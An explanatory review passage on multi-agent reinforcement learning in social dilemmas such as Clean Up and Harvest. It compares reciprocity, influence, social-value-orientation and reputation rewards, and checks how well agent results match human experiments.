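Altruistic agents help whether or not others do, whereas many people cooperate only if others cooperate. The best-known program for conditional cooperation is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the other player's last move. It won the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. But an agent in Clean Up cannot just copy a move, because no single move counts as cooperating.

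Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, solved this with two kinds of agent. An *innovator* is selfish and learns only from its own reward. An *imitator* also receives an intrinsic reward for being as nice as the innovator:

intrinsic reward = −(own niceness − innovator's niceness)²

An imitator loses as much reward by being nicer than the innovator as by being meaner, so its motive is to reciprocate rather than to help.

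The imitator estimates niceness from its own prospects. It learns to predict its future reward in two ways, once from the innovator's situation alone (V) and once from the situation together with the innovator's action (Q). The niceness of an action is the difference:

niceness = Q − V

An action is nice if it makes the imitator expect more reward than before. The imitator adds up how nice the innovator's actions are over time and gives older ones less weight, so it eventually forgives.

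Eccles and colleagues checked these estimates in a game called Coins. Two players each have a color and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other player's color makes the other player lose 2 points. Estimated niceness averaged −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and close to 0 for all other actions, so the imitator had learned which action harmed it without being given a definition of harm.

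The imitator then uses the same estimates to judge its own actions, assuming that whatever would hurt the imitator also hurts the innovator. It therefore needs to see the innovator's situation and actions, but not the innovator's rewards. The method works only if both agents have the same abilities and payoffs. In a simpler version, the researchers defined niceness themselves, for example as the number of times an agent had recently cleaned the river.

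In Clean Up and Harvest, one innovator played with four imitators. Being copied changes which actions benefit a selfish agent. In the four-player public goods game, a player who contributes a token gets back only 0.4. If the other three players each match that token, the first player gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.

The innovators learned to cooperate, and their groups earned far more than groups of selfish agents. In a typical Clean Up episode, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators followed. Imitators that copied only the innovator's typical moves, without matching its niceness, did no better than selfish agents.

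When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning, the copies soon cleaned less, showing that the innovators had not become altruistic.

In Coins, imitators did better than selfish agents but worse than an earlier program that planned ahead and switched between a fully cooperative policy and a fully selfish one. Eccles and colleagues think this program worked better because it responded more clearly to bad behavior. However, it needs an accurate model of the game and is harder to use where cooperation is a matter of degree.

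The imitators resemble the conditional cooperators in Zurich, except that they all follow one leader the researchers chose. Eccles and colleagues suggest that a group in which everyone adjusts to everyone else might be a better model of people in public goods games. But no agent in such a group would have four followers to make its cooperation worthwhile.

### A reward for influencing others

Jaques and colleagues wanted a social reward that didn't require a separate formula for each game or access to other agents' rewards. They chose to reward an agent, k, for affecting what another agent, j, does. After each step, k considers the other actions it could have taken and asks how j's behavior would have changed. The influence of k's action on j is:

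influence = Σ P(j's action, given what k did) × ln [P(j's action, given what k did) / P(j's action)]

The sum is over all the actions j could take. The denominator is j's policy averaged over all the actions k might have taken, weighted by their probability. The whole sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if k's action did not change j's probabilities. The influence reward is the sum of k's influence on all the other agents, and k's total reward is a weighted sum of the influence reward and its extrinsic reward.

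Suppose agent j can go left or right. It goes right with a probability of 0.9 if k goes right and 0.1 if k goes left, and k is equally likely to do either. On average, j then goes right with a probability of 0.5. When k goes right, it earns

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The reward also depends on how predictable k is:

| How often k goes right | j's average chance of going right | Reward when k goes right | Reward when k goes left | Average reward |
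|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.238 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | – | 0 |

A rare action earns more reward, but an agent that always does the same thing earns none, even if others follow it closely. The last column is the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one agent's action helps predict the other's. Jaques and colleagues prove that the influence reward equals this quantity on average, so an agent has to vary its behavior in ways that others respond to if it is to earn a lot.

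### Three experiments in Clean Up and Harvest

In the first experiment, between one and four of the five agents received the influence reward. These agents moved first, and the others could see their actions. The influencing agents also had direct access to the others' policies, so they could calculate exactly how the others would have reacted.

One influencing agent in Clean Up moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the others wandered about. Agents that could not see the orchard could therefore tell from its movement whether there were apples. Nobody had programmed this signal, but it fits the formula, because an agent can influence others by showing them something they don't know.

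In the second experiment, each agent also sent one symbol per step, which all the others received at the next step. The researchers trained the agents' ordinary actions on extrinsic reward alone and used the influence reward only for choosing symbols. In Clean Up, the messages worked best when agents chose them for influence alone, with no weight on collecting apples. Listeners mostly ignored the messages. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, but in those steps the symbol was clearly linked to the listener's next action.

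In the third experiment, each agent learned its own model of the other agents by predicting their next actions. It used this model to estimate its influence on them, so it no longer needed access to their policies. An agent was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions about them were more reliable.

The table shows the collective returns that Jaques and colleagues report, next to those of the inequity-averse agents from 2018.

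| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse agents | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned models | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the selfish agents in both games, but none beat the inequity-averse agents in both. Each result comes from only five training runs with different random seeds, using the best settings found in a search. The researchers also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the others then earned misleadingly high returns.

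### Influence, conformity and empowerment

The reward shares its name with the psychology of social influence, but it goes to the agent that influences others, while conformity experiments study the people who are influenced. In Asch's experiment, the accomplices would earn this reward for swaying the student, who would earn nothing for giving in. The reward is also not a social preference, because it doesn't depend on what anyone receives.

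Jaques and colleagues describe the influence reward as a social form of *empowerment*, an existing intrinsic reward for control over one's future surroundings. Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of the world, and the influence reward replaces that state with another agent's action. The closest idea in psychology is probably Robert White's, that people and animals need to have an effect on their surroundings. The influence reward is also closer than a fairness reward to what Oudeyer and Kaplan call intrinsic, because it is calculated by comparing probabilities, regardless of what the actions are useful for.

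*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that an agent earns the influence reward whether or not its influence benefits anyone. This is the reward's main weakness. Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in a small world where one agent could let another out of a box. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. But locking a free agent in a box would also change its behavior greatly, so the formula does not favor the kind action.

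Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways, and that the results may depend on the task and the weight of the influence reward. They argue that influence through messages avoids the problem of uncooperative influence. A listener can ignore a message, and because it learns only from its own extrinsic reward, it should respond only if doing so helps it. Such influence would be informational in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, with no pressure to agree.

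Jaques and colleagues report that agents whose behavior was more affected by messages also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. The messages may not explain the higher earnings, because agents that had learned the game better might both use messages more and collect more apples. They add that agents don't benefit from lying in these experiments because a liar would gradually lose influence, but that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

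### Later tests of the influence reward

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) tested the reward for messages in a simpler task. A speaker and a listener each saw a picture of a different digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and both earned a point if the listener gave the correct sum of the two digits. The table shows how many of 50 training runs led to useful communication.

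| Extra incentive | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Speaker rewarded for influencing the listener | 0% |
| Listener encouraged to respond to messages | 88% |
| Speaker encouraged to send different messages for different digits | 98% |
| Both kinds of encouragement | 100% |

The influence reward probably failed because the symbol that affects the listener most may be unrelated to the speaker's digit. In a second task, where one agent could see a treasure that only the other could reach, the influence reward again brought no significant improvement. Encouraging the listener to respond helped in both tasks. Similarly, in the first experiment by Jaques and colleagues, the best setting for Clean Up rewarded the influenced agents as well as the influencer. Being open to influence, which is closer to what Asch studied, may matter as much for coordination as being able to influence others.

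*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) compared the methods again in Clean Up and Harvest. Its inequity-averse agents received a penalty for earning more reward than other agents.

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 484 | 622 |
| Inequity-averse agents | 432 | 495 |
| Agents with the influence reward | 554 | 476 |

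In Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi's experiments, the influence reward helped in Clean Up but not in Harvest, and inequity aversion helped in neither. Their selfish agents in Clean Up earned over five times as much as those of Jaques and colleagues, probably in part because they were trained in that game with PPO, a newer learning algorithm. Heemskerk's master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also used PPO and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results in either game. Neither study tuned the settings for each method as Jaques and colleagues had, so the comparisons may be unfair to the social rewards. Still, the original advantage of those rewards may have come partly from how poorly the selfish agents learned.

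Other researchers have since rewarded influence for different purposes. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combine influence rewards with curiosity to encourage groups of agents to explore. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites versions that encourage helpful behavior in others, discourage harmful behavior or affect the rewards others receive.

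In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address harmful influence. In their example, two agents are chasing prey and one forces the other off a good route, which is strong influence but helps the prey escape. Their method estimates how an action changes teammates' situations over several steps, then multiplies this estimate by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team is doing better than expected. It outperformed the original influence reward in three simple simulated tasks. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, similarly combines an agent's influence on others' next actions with the value of those actions to the team.

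Both methods assume that the agents share a goal, so it is clear which influence is beneficial. In Clean Up, each agent has its own reward. To reward only beneficial influence there, a designer would have to decide how much each agent's reward counts and let the training process see those rewards, which Jaques and colleagues had set out to avoid.

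## Social value orientation in learning agents, 2019 to 2023

Psychologists have measured how much people care about others' rewards on a scale called social value orientation (SVO), and designers can use the same scale to set how much an agent cares. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers used the SVO angle, which expresses a position on this scale, to predict human drivers' behaviour and to train populations of agents that differ in how much they care about each other.

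### Estimating how selfish a driver is

To turn left across oncoming traffic, a self-driving car must predict whether the next driver will slow down for it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, assumed that each driver maximizes the psychologists' weighted sum, cos(θ) × own reward + sin(θ) × other's reward. A driver's reward depends on things like delay, comfort and the distance to other cars. The researchers learned its exact form from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101.

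Their program estimates a driver's angle from the driver's movements. For each of several possible angles, it calculates the path the driver would take, assuming the other drivers also respond as well as they can. It picks the angle whose path best matches what the driver actually did and uses it to predict what the driver will do next. The table shows the prediction errors for 92 merges onto the highway.

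| How the program models drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats other cars as moving obstacles (baseline) | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, and all are selfish | 0.947 |
| Each driver has one fixed angle, chosen to fit best | 0.821 |
| The program keeps updating each driver's angle | 0.753 |

Part of the 25% improvement that Schwarting and colleagues report comes from modeling drivers as responding to each other. The updated angles reduced the error by about 20% compared with the model of selfish drivers.

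These angles may not measure the same thing as the psychologists' tests. In one merge, the program's estimate for one driver changed from selfish to more prosocial when the driver dropped back to open a gap, then returned to selfish a few seconds later. People's scores on the slider test hardly change in a week. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than others, but a driver whose lane is about to end has to push in, whatever their character.

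*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises the further problem that a driver's reward is hard to divide into "own" and "other's". Avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so someone who brakes may be considerate or just careful. One way to tell such motives apart is to watch how behavior changes depending on who else is present. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) found that they could reliably separate agents' own goals from their altruism by placing the agents in different groups.

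Designers can also give a self-driving car its own angle. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the same weighted sum to reward cars as they learn to drive. It reports that traffic as a whole does best when the angle is between purely selfish and purely altruistic.

### A target for how rewards are divided

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took the angle from psychology but changed the formula. They first describe how rewards are divided at a given moment by a *reward angle*:

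reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent has 2 and the others have 6 on average, the reward angle is arctan(6/2) = arctan(3) = 71.6°. Each agent also has a target angle, which is its SVO, and loses utility when the actual angle differs from the target:

utility = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

The weight w sets how much the difference matters. The intrinsic reward uses rewards smoothed over time, as in the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, so that a single apple does not swing the angle from one extreme to the other.

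The table compares the two formulas for an agent that always has 2 while the others' average changes. The first three rows give the psychologists' utility, where higher is better. The last three give the distance from the target angle, where lower is better.

| | Others have 0 | Others have 2 | Others have 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weighted sum at 0°** | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Weighted sum at 45°** | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
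| **Weighted sum at 90°** | 0.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| **Distance from a target of 0°** | 0° | 45° | 71.6° |
| **Distance from a target of 45°** | 45° | 0° | 26.6° |
| **Distance from a target of 90°** | 90° | 45° | 18.4° |

In the psychologists' formula, a person at 0° is indifferent to what others get. An agent with a target of 0° loses utility when others gain, so it is closer to a competitive person than to the individualistic person it is named after. At 45°, a person in the psychologists' formula prefers the largest total, while an agent with the target formula prefers equal shares. McKee and colleagues point out that this makes agents with a target of 45° similar to inequity-averse agents.

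The reward angle also doesn't reflect the total amount of reward. An agent with a reward of 1 whose partners average 3 has the same angle as one with a reward of 2 whose partners average 6. An agent with a target of 90° still values its own apples, because its own reward stays in the formula at full weight, whereas a person at 90° in the psychologists' formula would give their own reward no weight.

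### Workers and eaters

People in a group differ in how much they care about others, but most earlier studies gave every agent the same social motive. McKee and colleagues tested whether a mixture works better. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so each agent kept meeting different partners.

They used Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each target of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose targets averaged between 15° and 75° with standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°.

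The table shows the collective return and the equality of rewards after training. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up return | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
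| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

These returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, since they would otherwise be far too high to be consistent with the median returns that McKee and colleagues also report. They therefore can't be compared with the returns of five-agent groups in earlier studies.

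In Clean Up, the mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much reward as the uniform altruists, and their rewards were much more equal. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the most, but a few agents received most of the reward.

In uniformly altruistic populations, agents split into two roles. Most worked for the group and ate few apples, which suited their altruistic target. A few ate the apples despite that target, since some agents had to take the rewards that each wanted the others to have. Each agent kept its role regardless of its partners. McKee and colleagues regard this as a failure because such an agent has learned only half of the game.

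They therefore also looked at the median return, which is what an agent in the middle of the population earns. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 across mixed populations and 15.8 across uniform ones. In Clean Up, it averaged 14.4 across mixed populations and 4.2 across uniform ones.

McKee and colleagues examined one high-earning population in each game, with an average target of 75°, to see how a successful mixture works. In Clean Up, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which prevented several agents from stripping the same patch.

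Dividing the work can also be a solution. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) let agents learn how much of their reward to share, so their orientations emerged during training. The agents settled into a stable division of labor and cooperated. Dividing the work is less of a problem if the agents that clean also get a share of the apples.

### Average orientation or diversity?

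McKee and colleagues credit the mixed populations' success to their diversity, but the experiment does not clearly separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target angle. They tested uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so their results don't show how a uniform population at 75° would have done.

A group of agents that all had the same target of 75° might have done well, because a target below 90° could prevent the split into workers and eaters. An agent that eats nothing while others eat has a reward angle of 90°. This is ideal for an agent with a target of 90°, but 15° too high for one with a target of 75°, which therefore has an extra reason to eat.

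The two kinds of population can be compared at the same average only at 45°. At that angle, the mixed populations earned slightly more in HarvestPatch, but their results varied widely. Neither kind earned much in Clean Up. The mixed populations had slightly lower equality in HarvestPatch and clearly lower equality in Clean Up.

In HarvestPatch, populations with a wider spread of targets had a slightly higher median return when the average target was high (p = 0.030). In Clean Up, where the mixed populations had their greatest success, the spread had no significant effect on median return (p = 0.30). The range of spreads was narrow, so a larger difference in spread might still have an effect.

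Diversity may also help prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) measured a population's diversity as the chance that two of its agents would choose different actions in the same situation. Training with more diverse partners improved agents' performance in some of the study's four games but not all.

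### Preparing for unfamiliar partners

Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023) studied this use of diversity more closely in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They went back to the psychologists' weighted sum and trained four agents together, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°.

The agents played three two-player games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken, in which each player does best by defecting against a cooperator but both do worst if both defect. Players walked around collecting green tokens, which stood for cooperating, and red ones, which stood for defecting. When two players met, their tokens determined their payoffs. A player with three green tokens and one red one, for example, counted as cooperating with a probability of 75%.

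Agents with higher angles collected a larger share of green tokens in all three games, whereas four selfish agents trained in the same way behaved similarly to one another. The result also held in a five-player game in which agents eat mushrooms. Some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, and others reward the rest of the group.

The researchers then trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as it could against these four. In the stag hunt, it learned to cooperate with partners that cooperated and to defect against those that defected. An agent trained against selfish partners always defected.

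Finally, they tested the new agents with unfamiliar partners, such as tit-for-tat players. The scores run from 0 for the worst agent tested to 1 for the best, averaged over all partners.

| Game | Trained against agents with varied SVO | Trained against selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

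Varied partners helped slightly in two games and hurt in the other two. Each result comes from only three training runs, so the small gains are weak evidence of a benefit.

The failure in the prisoner's dilemma follows from the weighted sum. The payoffs are the same as in this report's first example, where a player below 14.0° should always defect and one above 33.7° should always cooperate. None of the four angles falls between these thresholds, so the new agent met only unconditional defectors and unconditional cooperators. A selfish agent does best by defecting against both. The new agent never learned that some partners return cooperation, because it needed to train with partners whose behavior depends on how others treat them.

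These experiments do not resolve the question about Clean Up, because Madhushani and colleagues compared varied agents only with selfish ones, not with a population that shared one prosocial angle.

### Random and uncertain preferences

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained selfish agents to reciprocate. At the start of each training episode, the program divides the agents into random teams and gives each agent random weights for its own and its teammates' rewards. It scales each agent's weights to add up to 1, so an agent that draws 0.9 for itself and 0.3 for its only teammate receives 0.75 of its own reward plus 0.25 of its teammate's. This corresponds to an SVO angle of 18.4°.

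The agents see these weights only with random errors, and some agents are more uncertain than others. An agent that does not know whether its partner is a friend has to judge from the partner's behavior. Baker then tests the agents with no social preferences, so each cares only about its own reward.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained without these preferences always defected. Baker's agents learned to cooperate with each other and to defect more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocating in this way can be in a selfish agent's interest, though the selfish agents did not learn to do it. In Baker's game, mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 2 per round, or 20 over a training episode of average length (10 rounds). Defecting against a cooperator gives 4 once, and nothing more if the partner then stops cooperating.

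When both agents saw the weights with the same errors, they always defected. When the errors differed but both agents had the same amount of uncertainty, they learned to cooperate with each other, though they often cooperated even with a partner that always defected. Having agents sometimes play against earlier versions of themselves also helped, which exposed them to more kinds of behavior.

One of Baker's comparisons comes closer to separating diversity from average orientation. In some training runs, teammates shared rewards almost equally, while in others the weights varied widely. The average weight on a teammate's reward should be about the same in both cases, because the program draws each agent's weight on its own reward in the same way. Reciprocity appeared sooner when the weights varied more, and it never appeared with nearly equal sharing and no uncertainty. Variety itself seems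 to have helped agents learn reciprocity in a simple game, but this comparison does not show whether it affects what a population earns in Clean Up.

Baker also tested whether agents keep track of how others behave. Three agents took turns, with two playing while the third watched. An agent that had only watched usually cooperated with a partner it had seen cooperate and defected against one it had seen defect. The agents were less reliable when they had to remember an old ally over several rounds.

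Reciprocity does not always benefit everyone. In a simulated world called Oasis, there was enough food for only two of three agents. In some of Baker's experiments there, two agents formed a lasting alliance and the third suffered up to 90% of all deaths, although total deaths were still lower than among selfish agents.

In Clean Up and Harvest, Baker's agents earned about as much as agents trained with earlier methods, although the comparison is inexact because the learning algorithms differed. Random preferences were enough in these games, and adding uncertainty made little difference.

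### How people judge agents with different orientations

An agent's orientation may also affect whether people want to work with it. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 501 people played Coins with trained agents.

The agents used the psychologists' weighted sum of their own and the other player's rewards, with an angle θ of 0° or 45°. Taking a coin of the other player's color gives an agent 1 point and takes 2 from the other player, so its value to the agent is cos(θ) − 2 sin(θ), which is positive only below 26.6°. As expected, agents at 0° took every coin they could, and those at 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Two selfish agents scored about zero in total, because taking a coin of their own color adds 1 point to the pair's score, taking one of the other's color subtracts 1, and both colors are equally common.

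The researchers also made half of the agents clumsy by replacing 50% of their moves with random ones. After each game, people rated how warm and competent the agent seemed. In the first study, agents at 45° scored 2.52 for warmth and those at 0° scored 0.75, on a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 4. Clumsy agents seemed less competent than those without random moves (2.00 versus 2.53).

People preferred agents they considered warm. In the first two studies, they also liked competent-seeming agents slightly less, which the researchers had not expected. This may be because a competent selfish agent is better at taking people's coins. Consistent with this, people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one.

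In the third study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each additional point in their rating of the agent's warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would play with it again. Ratings of warmth and competence together predicted the choice better than the points people had earned.

Some people described the selfish agents as hostile, and one wanted to erase such an agent's character from the game. Others admitted taking coins from the prosocial agents because it was easy, and several said they felt bad about it. McKee and colleagues contrast this guilt with the earlier conclusion of Jurgis Karpus and colleagues that people are keen to exploit a benevolent AI. The two findings are compatible because people can feel guilty about exploiting an agent and still do it.

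## Reputation in learning agents, tested against human groups, 2021 to 2025

In Coins, each person played with a single agent, so the game couldn't show whether a group of agents behaves like a group of people. *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Clean Up by comparing 120 people, who played in groups of five, with agents that received an intrinsic reward for reputation.

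Hughes and colleagues chose reputation partly for a practical reason: experimenters have to be able to strengthen or weaken a motive to test it. As they point out in their 2025 paper on the experiment, traits such as social value orientation, and drives such as a dislike of inequality, are hard to change in a one-hour session. Experimenters can easily change whether participants are anonymous, however, and earlier experiments had shown that people give more when others can see what they do.

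### A penalty for doing less than the others

The reputation reward compares an agent's recent contribution, c, with the group's average, c̄:

intrinsic reward = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Each agent had its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own β, between 0.16 and 0.20. With an α of 2.7 and a β of 0.18, an agent four units below the average loses 2.7 × 4 = 10.8 points at that step, and an agent four units above it loses 0.18 × 4 = 0.72. An agent therefore loses 15 times as many points for doing too little as for doing too much by the same amount.

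An agent's contribution rises by 1 at every step in which it cleans, while 3% of the old total fades. An agent starting from zero that cleans for 30 consecutive steps reaches about 20. If the other four agents have done nothing, the group average is 4, so each of them is 4 below it.

This is the Fehr–Schmidt formula for inequity aversion, except that it compares an agent's contribution with the group's average instead of comparing its payoff with each other player's. Using contributions swaps the roles of the two weights, because an agent that cleans less than the others usually has more time to eat, so it is behind in contributions but ahead in payoffs. The large α therefore has the same effect as the dislike of being ahead in payoffs that led the 2018 agents to clean.

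Hughes and colleagues interpret the reward as a model of competitive altruism, in which people compete to appear more generous than others. The formula fits this only in part, because it penalizes an agent for being more generous than average and imposes no penalty if nobody cleans. It is closer to modelling a wish to keep up with the group. The reward also doesn't depend on a good reputation bringing the agent other benefits, as it often does for people.

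The strength of the reputation motive is unclear. Hughes and colleagues report that trained agents' intrinsic reward was always small compared with what they earned from apples, and conclude that it mainly helped the group discover cleaning. But the published formula implies large penalties. The agents earned about 0.12 points each per step. If all five have the same record and one cleans for a single step, the other four fall 0.2 behind the average and lose about 0.54 each. The program probably scaled contributions down in a way that neither paper describes, so we can't infer from the values of α and β how much weight the agents gave to reputation relative to apples.

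### The same game for people and agents

The participants, whose average age was 21.5, came from a pool of volunteers at University College London. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in an *identifiable* condition and seven in an *anonymous* one, and half of the groups started with the identifiable condition. Every point was worth half a penny. The instructions called the pollution "dirt" to avoid reminding people of environmental causes.

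In the identifiable condition, every player had a different color, and five bars showed how much each of them had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and people saw only their own bar. In both conditions, players could use a "ticketing" tool to fine each other, giving up 4 points to take 40 from someone else. For the agents, a fine still took 1 point from the player who issued it and 50 from the target. Afterwards, people rated on a seven-point scale how much they had worried about what others thought of their cleaning. The average was 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one.

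McKee and colleagues trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition, then divided each population into 24 groups of five and had every group play seven episodes. Identifiable agents received everyone's contribution record as a direct input. According to the 2021 paper, anonymous agents received such information only about agents within nine squares. The 2025 paper describes the information as corrupted by noise but reports identical results. At least one description must therefore be wrong or incomplete.

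The table shows the group averages. The F value compares the difference between the conditions with the unexplained variation. All eight F values are high enough that chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.0001).

| | Identifiable | Anonymous | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents: steps spent cleaning** | 422 | 299 | 1,090.7 |
| **People: steps spent cleaning** | 396 | 337 | 199.4 |
| **Agents: collective return** | 604 | 339 | 2,030.3 |
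| **People: collective return** | 1,227 | 982 | 89.4 |
| **Agents: territoriality** | 0.42 | 0.58 | 432.0 |
| **People: territoriality** | 0.36 | 0.42 | 138.4 |
| **Agents: turn taking** | 0.75 | 0.56 | 758.3 |
| **People: turn taking** | 0.62 | 0.58 | 29.4 |

When players were identifiable, both people and agents cleaned the river more and earned more. They were also less territorial (cleaning separate parts of the river) and took turns more (going to the river one after another).

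A high F value doesn't necessarily mean a large difference. Identifiability raised collective return by 78% for the agents but only 25% for the people, and cleaning by 41% for the agents and 18% for the people. The turn-taking score rose by 0.19 for the agents and 0.04 for the people. The two groups' totals are not comparable, because people played episodes of 2,000 steps and agents played 1,000, and apples grew back faster in the people's version.

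### Two papers about one experiment

The 2025 paper reports the same experiment as the 2021 paper, with the same 120 participants, statistics and results figures. It adds mostly interpretation, along with a check on whether the human groups improved with practice. They did not improve in either condition, whereas each agent learned from 100 million steps. The experiment therefore compares people with agents that have finished learning, and does not test whether people learn to cooperate in the way the agents do.

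Hughes and colleagues propose two regularities that any model of human behavior in Clean Up should reproduce: people cooperate when they can identify one another and track contributions, and this cooperation collapses when they are anonymous.

"Destroys" overstates the effect of anonymity, since anonymous groups still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones and earned 80% as much. One reason may be that even a selfish player sometimes gains by cleaning. McKee and colleagues counted people as cooperators in an episode if they cleaned for at least 76 steps, and compared how many apples cooperators and other players collected.

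| | The other four cooperate | None of the other four cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 372 | 150 |
| **You defect** | 466 | 110 |

A player gets more apples by free riding when others clean, but more by cleaning when nobody else does. These payoffs match the game of Chicken, not the prisoner's dilemma. Players chose how much to clean, so better players may also have cleaned more, but the payoffs suggest that some cleaning would continue without concern for reputation. A good model should therefore predict a moderate drop in cleaning when players are anonymous.

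### Would other agents have done the same?

Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity should not affect earlier agents that cooperate in Clean Up. Inequity-averse agents and those with a social value orientation respond to how rewards are divided, and reciprocating agents respond to how nice others are. Neither response depends on who the others are. If this is right, only the reputation agents reproduce the human results.

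But the reputation reward doesn't depend on identity either, since it uses only the agent's own contribution and the group's average. The anonymous agents cooperated less because they had worse information about contributions. An agent in the orchard that can't tell that others are cleaning has little evidence that it is contributing less than they are. Worse information might also reduce cooperation among the earlier agents. The imitators of Eccles and colleagues need to observe the innovator's actions, and inequity-averse agents need information about others' rewards. Hughes and colleagues did not train any of these agents under anonymity, so their claim is an untested prediction.

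They don't claim that concern for reputation explains why the human groups cooperated, and they accept that models with other motives may fit the results equally well. They also acknowledge that their agents know from the start that cleaning earns a good reputation. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and Yao (2025) avoid a fixed standard of this kind by having agents learn to assign reputations to each other.

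### What a match can prove

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler argue that a close match between a theory and data means little by itself. We also need to know which results the theory rules out, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether those results were plausible in the first place.

By this standard, the increase in cleaning is weak evidence. The researchers chose a reward that penalizes agents for cleaning less than average, set its weights, and showed the agents how much everyone contributed, so removing much of that information was likely to reduce cleaning. The papers also don't show how the results change with other values of α and β, so it is hard to tell which outcomes the model could not have produced.

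The 2021 paper presents the human data as a test of the model's predictions, while the 2025 paper describes the model as built after the human result, to capture it. The order matters because a prediction made before anyone has seen the data is stronger evidence than a model built to match them.

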